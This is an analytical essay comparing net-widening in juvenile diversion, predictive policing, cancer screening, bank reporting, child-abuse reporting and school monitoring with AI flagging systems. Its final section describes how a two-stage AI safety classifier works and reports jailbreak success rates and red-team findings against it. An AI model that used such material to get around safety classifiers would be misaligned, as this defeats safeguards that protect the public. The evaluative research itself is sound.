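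A program can also do good while widening the net. In *The efficacy of prosecutor-led, adult diversion for misdemeanor offenses*, Nguyen studied a program for adults charged with minor crimes. Participants were less likely to be convicted again, but in the short term the program drew in defendants whose cases prosecutors or courts would normally have dismissed. Over the longer term, the program curtailed this widening by leading to many more expungements, in which a court clears a person's record.

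### Does entering the system harm people?

If formal processing did no harm, net-widening would mainly waste money. In *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2013) summarized their review of 29 randomized trials with 7,304 juveniles, published between 1973 and 2008. None of the juveniles had yet been found guilty of the current offense. The trials assigned some to continue through the juvenile justice system and others to diversion, either with a service such as family counseling or with only a talk before release.

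The review measures the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A negative number means that the youths who went through the system did worse.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Share who reoffended, first follow-up | −0.11 | −0.22 to 0.02 |
| Share who reoffended, longest follow-up | −0.15 | −0.265 to −0.035 |
| Number of offenses | −0.23 | −0.41 to −0.06 |
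| Severity of offenses | −0.14 | −0.33 to 0.05 |
| Offenses the youths themselves reported | −0.15 | −0.40 to 0.10 |

Petrosino and colleagues convert the first figure to an increase of about 5% to 6% in the share who reoffended. The effects are small, and three of the five intervals include zero, but all five effects are in the same direction, and there is no sign that formal processing reduced crime.

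It is less clear that processing made young people commit more crime. Most of these outcomes come from official records, and Petrosino and colleagues note that police may watch a youth more closely after a court has labelled him, so he could be rearrested more often for the same behaviour. A count of rearrests, like a count of flags, rises with both offending and surveillance. Self-reports avoid this problem and also point to harm, but only five trials collected them and the interval is wide.

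The kind of diversion also matters. The effect on the share who reoffended was −0.04 in trials that compared formal processing with simple release, and −0.16 in trials that compared it with diversion to a service. So at least part of the average difference may come from services helping rather than from court doing harm. On the number of offenses, court looked worse than simple release (−0.36), but that figure comes from three trials.

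Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018) reached a similar conclusion about diversion by police in a later review, *Police-initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, which combined 19 evaluations, 13 of them randomized. They found that diversion modestly reduced later delinquency among low-risk youths compared with traditional processing, and recommended it for young people with little or no earlier involvement with the justice system.

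The trials show that diversion is at least as good as court, but they don't measure its effect on youths caught by net-widening, who would otherwise have gone home. Supporters of a new program can therefore easily misuse these results. Petrosino and colleagues say that their data do not support extending diversion to juveniles whom the system would not have processed. CJCJ cites one study, by the California researchers Ted Palmer and Roy Lewis, that made the more relevant comparison. It found that first-time offenders in diversion programs did no better than a comparison group who received no intervention.

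Costs support the same conclusion. If court and diversion lead to equal amounts of crime, diversion is the better choice because it is usually cheaper. Doing nothing is better than diversion for the same reason if those two lead to equal amounts of crime.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

Diversion programs relied on officials' judgment to select participants. In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department began using a statistical model to identify people at high risk of involvement in gun violence, and its Strategic Subjects List named 426 of them. This process is probably the closest criminal justice equivalent to a safety classifier with a review trigger, because a model scored people, staff reviewed the highest scores and police officers then decided what to do.

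The model used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim. Being arrested with someone who later became a homicide victim counted as a first-degree link. Being arrested with someone who had been arrested with a later victim counted as a second-degree link. The model scored each person by adding up his links over five years, giving recent ones more weight. Each of the city's 22 police districts was to receive the names of its 20 highest scorers and anyone else at the top of the scale. Police staff then revised the list using what they knew from other sources.

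*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated this first version for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Some people with high scores had stayed off the list, either because their district had many high scorers or because staff had left them out, which made a comparison possible. From 17,754 former arrestees with at least one link to a homicide victim, Saunders and colleagues built a comparison group by giving more weight to those who most resembled the people on the list in age, race, arrest history and links. The two groups still differed somewhat in risk score, so the analysis also adjusted for that. They then compared the two groups' outcomes over the following year.

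| Outcome over one year | Estimated odds for listed people relative to comparison group | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of a shooting | 0.80 | 0.37 to 1.75 |
| Victim of a murder | 1.04 | 0.28 to 3.85 |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 | 1.24 to 6.70 |

The ranges follow from the standard errors that Saunders and colleagues report. They found no effect on victimization, but the ranges are wide enough to include a large benefit or a large harm, because shootings and murders were rare even among people on the list. Citywide homicides fell by about four a month after the list came out. But the researchers found a drop at least as large when they tested each of the six previous months as the start date, so the decline had begun before the list came out.

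The clearest result was the increase in arrests for shootings, but it was based on only nine people on the list and five in the matched group. The increase might mean that the list helped police catch people who had shot someone, that officers more readily suspected people because they were on it, or that the attention provoked violence. Police told the researchers that they looked at the list for possible suspects after a shooting. Saunders and colleagues thought this was a more likely explanation than the attention provoking violence, but more than a third of the relevant arrests of listed people had no recorded date for the shooting. The list may have helped police solve some crimes, but the study did not show that it prevented any.

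Arrests are also a poor measure of how well such a list works, because the department that made the list also made the arrests. Victimization is closer to an independent measure. If the evaluation had counted only arrests, the pilot could have looked like a success.

One likely reason for the lack of an effect on victims is that the police had no plan for helping them. District commanders received names and wide discretion. More than two-thirds of 48 presentations at the department's performance meetings did not mention the list. Most districts told officers to make contact with the people on it, either by visiting them or when they happened to notice them. Officers were about 50% more likely to record a stop or conversation with people on the list than with people in the comparison group. One district sent a commander and someone from a social-service group to warn people of their risk,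 but the other 21 had no comparable program.

The model's performance shows how hard it is to predict rare events. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average Chicago resident, but only three of the 426 were murdered during the year, out of 405 victims in the city. Precision and recall for murder were therefore both below 1%. The developers later reported that 29% of the top 400 people in an improved version were involved in gun violence over 18 months. That is a far better prediction, but it does not show whether the police can use it to prevent deaths.

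The list intensified police attention to people already in the net more than it widened the net. Its members had an average of nearly 19 earlier arrests, so the police already knew them well. But the list could also bring extra attention to people who were not under court supervision and whom the model had selected as possible victims. The model didn't distinguish likely shooters from likely victims, who presumably need different responses from the police.

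### How far the comparison with AI flagging holds

Cohen's three kinds of net have recognizable counterparts in the systems that AI companies run.

| | Juvenile diversion | AI flagging |
|---|---|---|
| Wider | Youths whom police would have sent home | Users whose conversations nobody would have read |
| Denser | A volunteer for 18 weeks instead of a short adjournment | Review of a user's earlier behaviour, longer storage of a flagged chat |
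| Different | New programs alongside the courts | Company referrals and alerts to parents alongside tips from relatives, teachers and neighbours |

The resemblance to net-widening is strongest when AI companies create new channels for reporting people. When a chatbot company starts making referrals to the police, its reports add to the calls they already get from worried relatives, and some will concern people nobody would have called about. A flag can also thicken the net, which means increasing control over a user who was already in it, as when Anthropic keeps a flagged chat that the user has deleted.

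AI flagging also takes in low-risk people, partly for the same reason diversion did. Saul compared intake referees to officials who have to predict dangerousness. These officials run less risk if they wrongly predict violence than if they wrongly predict none. Similarly, an AI company can expect public blame if it doesn't report a user who later kills someone, but it may hear little about it if it refers a harmless person, especially since none of the companies Cheon and colleagues studied said they tell users after a referral. Low thresholds add to the problem because, when danger is rare, most of the extra people they flag are harmless.

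Some diversion agencies earned money for each additional client. An AI company instead pays for each additional review and may lose customers whom it blocks by mistake, so, unlike those agencies, it has a reason to limit how many cases it flags.

A deeper difference is that diversion programs were supposed to replace formal hearings, so it was damning to find that three-quarters of a program's participants would never have had one. AI companies don't promise that most flags will replace anything. Nobody scored these conversations before chatbots, so nearly everyone a classifier flags would once have been left alone. Net-widening in the literal sense is therefore close to certain, and pointing it out settles very little. It is more useful to ask whether the people flagged, or those around them, end up better off.

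The original test applies when a company introduces a mild response as a substitute for a severe one. Suppose a company that suspends 1,000 users a month begins sending warnings, which it says will replace some suspensions. If it then sends 300 warnings and suspends 700 users, the warnings probably did replace suspensions. If it sends 300 warnings and still suspends 1,000 users, it has probably widened the net, as in CJCJ's example, unless violations also rose. Prichard's method of adding the old and new responses together would be a good start, and a company could do it with records it already has.

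The analogy is weakest for blocked replies. A student who can't get an answer about a virus loses some time and perhaps some trust in the product, but he doesn't get a court record or a probation officer, and his teachers don't hear about it. The trials of formal processing therefore can't be used to estimate the harm from a block. They are more relevant to more severe responses. A ban can cut someone off from work stored in his account, and a referral can put him into the criminal justice system. But the trials involved juveniles accused of mostly minor offenses, who may respond differently from an adult whom police question about a conversation with a chatbot.

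Some flagged people also need help that they would not otherwise get. *Timely Intervention or Trapping Minnows?* makes this point about drug users, for whom net-widening may be a threat from a criminal justice perspective but a benefit from a health perspective. The same applies to a teenager who tells a chatbot, and nobody else, that he wants to die. A system that leaves him alone avoids widening the net but does not get him help. Critics of diversion tended to assume that children were better off if the police ignored them, which could be wrong for children in real trouble.

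But flagging people who need help doesn't guarantee that they get it, as the Chicago list showed, or that the help works, as Palmer and Lewis found with first-time offenders. A company that justifies a wider net on health grounds must show that its alerts, hotline messages or referrals improve health.

A chatbot company will have a harder time showing this than Saul did. His court kept a file on every youth in the control group, so he could look up what happened to those the program turned away. When its reviewers dismiss a flag, the company may see the user's next conversation, but it usually can't learn whether he hurt himself or someone else. It could more easily ask the reviewers what they would have done without the flag, but when Saul's referees answered that kind of question, they gave the most favorable picture of the program.

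## What happened when medicine, banking, child protection and schools detected more cases?

Cancer researchers can follow people more easily than a chatbot company can, because death registries cover everyone in a country, screened or not. Researchers can therefore compare the number of cancers doctors find with the number of deaths. In South Korea, diagnoses and deaths moved very differently.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

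South Korea launched a national cancer screening program in 1999. It didn't cover the thyroid, a gland in the neck, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans of it. By 2014, about 19% of adults said they had been screened for thyroid cancer in the previous two years, according to *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2020). The figures below come from *Clarifying the misinterpretation of case-fatality rate as mortality in thyroid cancer studies* (2025) by Jung, Park and Kang, who work at the country's cancer registry.

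| Year | New diagnoses | Deaths | Deaths per 100,000 people, adjusted for age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 12,833 | 330 | 1.28 |
| 2008 | 27,373 | 347 | 1.22 |
| 2012 | 44,798 | 376 | 1.06 |
| 2015 | 25,576 | 341 | 0.85 |
| 2018 | 29,070 | 372 | 0.80 |

Diagnoses more than tripled in seven years, while the number of deaths rose slightly. Adjusted for the aging of the population, the death rate fell by 17% between 2005 and 2012, and screening may have contributed to that. But the rate fell by another 20% over the next three years, when doctors were finding far fewer cancers. A delayed benefit from the earlier scans could explain part of the later fall.

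Comparisons within the country also suggest that the scans did little to prevent deaths. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared 16 regions. Screening had a correlation of 0.77 with diagnoses, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and −0.08 with deaths. The 95% interval for the correlation with deaths runs from −0.59 to 0.63, so a moderate benefit or harm remains possible.

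Kang and colleagues found that in 2012 doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 148 of every 100,000 people in the richest fifth of the population and 85 in the poorest fifth, yet the poorest had the highest death rate. This doesn't by itself show that screening saved richer people, because they also died less often of lung cancer and stroke. Doctors rarely overdiagnose those two diseases, and richer people had fewer diagnoses of them.

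The most likely explanation for most of the increase is overdiagnosis, in which doctors find a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive because the diagnosis is correct. The equivalent in AI flagging is correctly flagging a user who wrote about killing someone but would never have done it.

Overdiagnosis hurt people because doctors treated what they found. About 93% of newly diagnosed patients had surgery. *What overdiagnosis looks like* (Lumley, 2014) quotes an analysis of more than 15,000 Koreans who had the operation. Of these patients, 11% developed hypoparathyroidism, a hormone deficiency that lowers calcium in the blood, and 2% had a paralyzed vocal cord. Most patients need replacement hormones for life.

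In 2014 some Korean doctors publicly criticized thyroid cancer screening, and the press covered their criticism. Diagnoses that year were 26% lower than the year before. They have since started to rise again, according to Jung and Jung (*Shifting Cancer Landscapes in Korea*, 2026). No randomized trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works, according to the review *Beyond Overdiagnosis*.

### How survival can improve when nobody lives longer

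Doctors often judge a screening program by five-year survival, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. This measure can rise sharply even if screening helps nobody. Suppose doctors screen a town once for a cancer they can't treat effectively.

| | Fast cancers | Slow cancers | Harmless tumors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases with symptoms each year | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Time a scan can find them before symptoms | 1 year | 4 years | Symptoms never appear |
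| Time from symptoms to death | 2 years | 4 years | No deaths |
| Cases found by one round of screening | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Alive five years after screening | 0 | 30 | 50 |

Without screening, doctors diagnose 20 people a year, all of whom die within four years, so five-year survival is 0%. Screening finds the disease in 100 people, 80 of whom are alive five years later. Five-year survival rises to 80%, although everyone dies on the same day as they would have without screening.

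Part of the improvement comes from length bias. Fast and slow cancers cause symptoms equally often, but slow ones stay detectable for four times as long, so the scan finds four times as many slow cancers as fast ones. Lead-time bias then makes the patients with slow cancers appear to live longer. They still die four years after their symptoms would have appeared, but doctors measure survival from an earlier diagnosis, so three-quarters of them survive past five years. The 50 people with harmless tumors are overdiagnosed, and they all survive because their tumors would never have killed them.

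A classifier probably has a length bias too, because someone who writes about violence for months gives it many more chances to raise a flag than someone who decides to act in an afternoon, who may give it none. The people it flags may therefore be those with the most time to change their minds.

The National Cancer Institute's *Crunching Numbers* describes a survey of 412 American physicians, of whom 76% wrongly believed that better five-year survival proves that a test saves lives. About half wrongly believed that finding more cancers proves it.

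The same problem led to a dispute over the Korean figures. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, followed 434,228 patients. Thyroid cancer killed 0.76 per 1,000 patients per year among those diagnosed in 2013 and 2.70 among those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues suggested that doctors might now be overlooking high-risk patients.

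Jung and colleagues replied that doctors had stopped diagnosing so many harmless tumors, so the patients who were still diagnosed had more dangerous cancers on average. They also noted that researchers had followed the 2018 patients for a shorter time, and that deaths are most common in the first year after diagnosis. The reply is convincing overall, because the death rate in the whole population fell over the same period, but the changing mix of cancers doesn't explain everything. The share of cancers that had spread beyond the thyroid rose after 2012 but returned to its old level by 2018, so the shorter follow-up probably accounts for much of the final increase.

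An AI company could make the same mistake with its flagged users. If it raised its threshold, a larger share of the users it still flagged might go on to commit violence, even if total violence stayed the same.

### A screening test that did save lives

The American National Lung Screening Trial randomly assigned more than 53,000 current and former heavy smokers, aged 55 to 74, to two groups of almost equal size. One group was assigned three yearly low-dose CT scans, and the other three yearly chest X-rays. Earlier studies had found that X-ray screening doesn't reduce lung cancer deaths, so the X-ray group could reasonably stand in for unscreened people. *Why and how would we implement a lung cancer screening program* gives the results after a median of 6.5 years.

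| | CT scan | Chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancers diagnosed | 1,060 | 941 |
| Deaths from lung cancer | 356 | 443 |

The CT group had 13% more lung cancer diagnoses and 20% fewer lung cancer deaths. About 320 people had to be screened three times to prevent one such death. The benefit per person was small because most heavy smokers would not have died of lung cancer in those years anyway.

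The extra diagnoses were also mostly early ones. Fernández‐Sáenz, de la Torre‐Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Screening for lung cancer*, looked at trials with at least six years of follow-up after screening ended. If screening only finds cancers earlier, the other group should eventually have as many diagnoses. In the American trial, the excess of cancers in the CT group shrank to about 1%. In three smaller European trials that compared CT with no screening, an estimated 7% of detected cancers were overdiagnosed, but the interval runs from below zero to 24%, so overdiagnosis could still be considerable.

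It is less certain whether CT screening lengthens lives overall. Deaths from all causes were 6.7% lower in the CT group at first, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after a median of 12.3 years, according to *What is the balance of benefits and harms for lung cancer screening*. *Lung Cancer Screening with Low-Dose CT in Smokers*, a combined analysis of eight trials, found 12% fewer lung cancer deaths with screening but no proof that it reduced total deaths. Total deaths are a stricter test because they include people killed by the follow-up or treatment, but they are also a noisy measure because most participants who died did not die of lung cancer.

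### Banks and the boy who cried wolf

A wider search in medicine found cases that didn't matter, and in banking it may have made important cases harder to find. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect a customer of money laundering, and the government's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) passes the reports to investigators. Regulators can fine a bank for missing a case but not for reporting an innocent customer, and banks have reported such customers, including Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader.

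Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, built a mathematical model of this arrangement. A bank examines a transfer and gets a signal that it looks suspicious or doesn't. The signal is sometimes wrong. The bank then files a report or stays silent, and the government decides how hard to investigate. In the model, a bank that wants to keep its costs down reports a transfer when

chance that it is laundering × chance that investigators uncover it anyway × fine > cost of filing the report

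Suppose a bank handles 100,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are laundering, and its signal is right 90% of the time.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Laundering among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only transfers that look suspicious | 10,800 | 900 | 1 in 12 |
| Every transfer | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

If a report costs $50 to file and investigators uncover 5% of unreported laundering, a bank will report suspicious-looking transfers once the fine exceeds $12,000. An innocent-looking transfer has about a 1 in 900 chance of being laundering. Once the fine exceeds $892,000, the expected fine for not reporting such a transfer is more than the $50 cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. Investigators then receive a list of all the bank's transfers, with nothing to indicate which ones looked suspicious.

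(The lower limit ignores the cost of examining transfers in the first place. Including it would raise the fine needed to make the bank look at all.)

Raising fines from zero therefore helps at first and then does harm. In the model, investigators who receive a report on every transfer prosecute no more laundering than investigators who receive none. Takáts calls this rise and fall the "Information Laffer curve", after the Laffer curve in economics, on which very high tax rates bring in less revenue.

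The result depends on two conditions. Banks are penalized for failing to report suspicious activity but not for false alarms, and they can't convey everything they know about a customer in a short report. A law that punished AI companies only for failing to refer dangerous users would recreate the first condition. The second might apply less, because a company could send the conversation itself along with its assessment, though the police would still have to read it.

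Takáts compared the model with American data. FinCEN's fines for failing to report rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year before the September 11 attacks in 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. In 2005, FinCEN complained that banks were filing reports whether or not the conduct was suspicious.

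This fits the theory but doesn't prove it. The data cover one country over a few years, and prosecutors may have changed their priorities after the attacks. Takáts also had to assume that the amount of laundering, which nobody can measure well, stayed constant.

Later evidence is mixed. American reports rose from about 840,000 in 2014 to more than 1.1 million in 2019, according to Gao (2022). RUSI's *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken* describes a study of Italian reports from 2009 to 2021. In that study, one report in 16 added relevant information to an existing criminal case, and one in 99 led to a new investigation. The reports appeared to become less accurate as their number grew.

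But Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, found that inspections of Italian banks increased reporting, and not only of low-quality reports. They compared changes at inspected banks with changes at other banks, which gives stronger evidence than a national trend. The two findings are compatible if the inspected banks had been reporting too little, since Takáts's curve rises before it falls.

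Takáts proposed lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report, so that a bank would bear some of the cost of a false alarm. He also concluded that fines should be lower for more harmful crimes. Investigators already look harder for those crimes, so a bank that fails to report them is more likely to be caught, and a smaller fine is enough to deter it.

None of this research shows whether drug trafficking or terrorism fell. Prosecutions and convictions are better measures than reports, but they come from the same enforcement system.

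### When more people must report child abuse

Since the early 1960s, every American state has passed a law requiring certain professionals to report child abuse. The first laws covered doctors who saw serious injuries. States later added other professions and other kinds of harm, and some now require every adult to report, a policy called universal mandatory reporting.

Ho, Gross and Bettencourt (2017), in *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse*, tested whether universal mandatory reporting finds more abused children. They used national data on 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013, and compared all reports with confirmed ones in places with and without the policy. The universal laws were not associated with finding more children at risk, according to Penn LDI's *Preventing Child Abuse*.

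This result is discouraging for the policy, but the comparison covers only one year. States that adopted such laws may have differed from the others in how much abuse they had or how readily their agencies confirmed it. A study that followed the same states before and after a change in the law would be more convincing.

Child Trends, a research organization, studied neglect using national data from 2019 and found that reporting mandates did not, overall, promote accurate detection. It measured accuracy by the substantiation rate, the share of reports that an agency confirms after investigating. This rate is a form of precision and doesn't measure how many neglected children an agency finds. If a new law raised reports from 1,000 to 2,000 and confirmed cases from 200 to 300, the rate would fall from 20% to 15%, but the agency would have found 100 more neglected children. But the national data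 leave out reports that agencies rejected without investigating, so the laws may have produced more useless reports than the rate suggests.

The number of confirmed cases also depends partly on the reporting system. An agency can't confirm a case that nobody reports, and it may investigate less carefully when it is overloaded. Serious injuries and deaths would be a better test, although deaths are so rare that a single state might need many years of data.

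### Too many tips for the police

Online platforms now send so many reports of child exploitation that the police have to choose which ones to investigate. In *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024), Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues studied NCMEC's CyberTipline by interviewing dozens of people at technology companies, police forces and NCMEC. They found that the tipline leads to children being rescued and offenders being prosecuted, and called it "enormously valuable". But officers often can't tell which reports are most urgent, partly because many platforms send low-quality reports.

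When police have limited time to investigate, detecting more children in danger can lead to fewer being helped. A hypothetical police unit can investigate 50 tips a month and cannot tell which are urgent. If it receives 100 tips, of which 10 concern a child in immediate danger, it will reach about 5 of those children. If platforms widen detection and send 1,000 tips, of which 20 are urgent, it will reach only about one.

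More investigators and better reports would both help. If each tip contained enough detail for officers to identify the urgent ones, the same unit could reach all 20 children. OpenAI's reports go into the same queue, so their effect depends on what they contain as well as how many there are.

Interviews can reveal this kind of problem but not measure it. Grossman and colleagues did not estimate how many children the police missed because of weak reports. Some things have since improved, as Pfefferkorn wrote a few months later in *Marking Progress in the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (2024).

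### Software that reads pupils' accounts

School monitoring is the closest of these cases to AI companies' systems. Thousands of American school districts use products such as Gaggle and Lightspeed Alert, which scan what pupils write on school accounts and devices for signs of violence, self-harm or bullying. Alerts go to school staff and sometimes to the police. Lurye (2025) obtained figures from several districts for *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, an Associated Press investigation.

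In Lawrence, Kansas, the monitoring software Gaggle alerted the school district to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 that came from homework. The software flagged photography students for nudity and deleted their pictures, but backups later showed that the alarm was false. One student said it had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

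Precision of about a third is high for rare-event detection, but it is a generous measure because it counts every alert that officials considered a real issue, however minor. Vendors don't disclose their false alarm rates, so the public learns them only where a district tracks them.

The number of alerts varies widely between school districts. The Associated Press' *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* reports that nearly 2,200 pupils in Vancouver, Washington, were the subject of an alert in one year. That was about 10% of enrollment, and at one arts school it was about a quarter. In Polk County, Florida, a district of more than 100,000 pupils, the school safety program received nearly 500 alerts in four years, or roughly one a year for every 800 pupils. Pupils in Vancouver are surely not 80 times as likely to be in danger as pupils in Polk County, so the districts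 probably use different settings and count different things.

The Polk County alerts led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, about one for every seven alerts, under a Florida law that lets authorities require a mental health evaluation. Some of those evaluations may have prevented a suicide. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that many children remember the experience as traumatic and damaging. The district's figures don't show how the 72 pupils fared afterwards.

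After friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee wrote in a school chat, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle's software flagged the message, and police arrested her that morning. According to her family, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had misused the product and should have treated the message as a "teachable moment". But a state law passed that year required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. The harm came from combining a sensitive detector with a rule that allowed no discretion.

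Monitoring can also expose pupils' private information, even when the school treats them kindly. Reporters who requested records from the Vancouver district inadvertently received access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, according to the Associated Press' *Takeaways from our investigation on AI-powered school surveillance*. Anyone with the link could read the documents without a password.

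Supporters say the software saves lives. Lawrence officials say it detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. At least one of those alerts probably helped someone. But to estimate how many lives the software saved, researchers would have to compare suicide attempts or deaths among similar pupils with and without it.

Staff also defend the false alarms. A counselor in Vancouver said the alarms let her meet pupils she might not otherwise have met. Those meetings may well do some good, but juvenile diversion became a program for children who had barely broken the law through the same reasoning. Schools can arrange for counselors to meet more pupils without reading the pupils' essays.

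Lawrence stopped using Gaggle in the 2025–26 school year. It switched to another monitoring product, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Students allege continued unconstitutional AI digital monitoring*, and current and former students are still suing.

### What made detection useful

The benefit of finding more true cases can be written as

harm prevented = additional true cases found × share that would have led to harm × share of that harm the response prevents

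If any of the three terms is close to zero, so is the benefit. Korean doctors found tens of thousands of additional cancers, but very few would have killed anyone. Most of the lung cancers in the American trial would have progressed, and treating them earlier prevented some of the deaths. The Chicago police list failed on the last term because most districts had no plan for protecting the very high-risk people it named.

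The terms also affect one another. When a company lowers a threshold, the additional people it flags are usually less dangerous than those it had already flagged, so the second term falls. The third term also falls if the new cases use up responders' time, a problem Takáts described in banking and Grossman and colleagues found among the police. Past some point, a more sensitive system can prevent less harm than the one it replaced, even before counting the harm to people flagged by mistake.

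For school software, only the first term is known, and only roughly. Lawrence officials know how many alerts they took seriously, but not how many of the pupils involved would have come to harm without help, or how often the school's response prevented harm.

Only an external outcome can show whether the last two terms are large enough to matter. Thyroid scans and lung scans both found more cancers. Thyroid scans looked far better by the number found, but death records showed that the lung scans were the ones saving lives.

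## Does blocking a flagged AI output prevent the harm?

Blocking a reply is the fastest response to a flag, and it can stop the user from reading the answer. But it prevents harm only if the user needed that answer and couldn't get it elsewhere.

For people who are trying to cause harm, the benefit of blocking can be written as a product:

harm avoided = attempts × share caught × share with no equal substitute × increase in the chance of success from the AI's help × harm per success

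Suppose 1,000 people a year ask a chatbot to help them commit some crime.

| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 1,000 people |
| Share caught | 90% | 900 correct flags |
| Share with no equal substitute | 40% | 360 people lose the help |
| Increase in the chance of success | From 2% to 3% | 3.6 crimes avoided |

The company records 900 correct flags, and its blocks prevent 3.6 crimes by reducing the number of people who succeed from 30 to 26.4 out of 1,000. Even if people had no substitute for the chatbot, a perfect classifier could prevent only 10 crimes, because 20 people would have succeeded without the chatbot.

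If the company improves its classifier to catch 99% of attempts, it records 90 more flags and prevents about 0.4 more crimes. If a rival then releases an equally good model with no classifier, and the share of people without a substitute drops from 40% to 10%, the company records the same number of flags but its blocks prevent only about one crime a year.

Multiplying averages like this assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. Skilled people are more likely to get past a classifier, to know of another source and to succeed. The people a block stops may therefore be less dangerous than average, which would make 3.6 too high. But AI might help the least skilled people most, which would raise the estimate.

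### How much does a classifier catch?

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that screens conversations in two stages.

As Claude writes a reply, it computes internal numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. A simple classifier called a linear probe uses a learned weighted sum of these numbers to score how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Claude computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation, and Anthropic can run it on every exchange. The probe averages its scores over a stretch of text so that one odd word doesn't trigger a flag.

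If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic made by further training a small Claude model. This classifier reads the reply together with the request, because a reply can seem harmless on its own. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the second classifier at 0.45, and the system refuses if that score is high enough. Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second check.

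Anthropic tested the system on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting in December 2025. This was a "shadow deployment", which normally means the system scores traffic without acting on it. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, about one in 110 of those escalated. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1% more computation, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

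Anthropic's announcement gives 0.05% as the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. If dangerous queries are very rare, the false positive rate is still low, at most slightly above 0.05%.

The announcement also describes the 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system. The original figure comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where the first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a random sample of 5,000 conversations. Cunningham and colleagues compared several systems on production traffic and measured a 0.073% refusal rate for the previous generation. The drop from that rate is about a third. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final one. Much of the 87% therefore probably reflects different thresholds and ways of measuring.

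Evidence about how much the classifiers catch comes from staged attacks. In tests of the first generation, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. People spent about 1,700 hours attacking the newer system and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

We can't simply multiply by the catch rate per attempt, because one person can try many times. If a system stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. But a complicated project needs many answers, and users who keep trying may lose their account. So the share of projects that a classifier stops could be higher or lower than the share of prompts it stops.

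A person who gets past a classifier may get worse help from the model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two techniques that had worked against older classifiers. Its accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. The product omits this benefit because it counts every missed attempt as one that received the model's full help.

### Harmful advice that never reached the reader

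Some harmful replies go to people who never wanted anything harmful, such as someone asking how to sleep better. Other sources of bad advice matter much less in these cases, because a person who gets good advice instead has no reason to look for them.

A team mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, tested a filter for such replies in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed a hobby. A classifier checked every reply before the participant saw it, and the system replaced any flagged reply with a new one.

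The researchers later reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged that 0.09% of all replies potentially contained harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one of them. Pareto, which helped build the classifier, concludes in its case study *You Can't Prompt Your Way to Safety* that "zero harmful messages were delivered".

The study doesn't establish that blocking flagged replies prevented the harm. The researchers reviewed only those replies, so the filter's recall, the share of harmful replies it caught, is unknown. If recall was 80%, one harmful reply reached a participant for every four the filter caught. The replacement replies had to pass the same classifier, which would have missed the same kinds of harm.

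The classifier was 96% accurate in testing, but the test used relatively easy cases. The team trained it on about 6,300 examples of advice that professionals had rated from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). The professionals often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.35 for medical advice and only 0.11 for mental health advice. The team removed the examples with the most disagreement, and the 96% test also left out everything rated 2. The classifier was 70% accurate when it had to choose among all five ratings.

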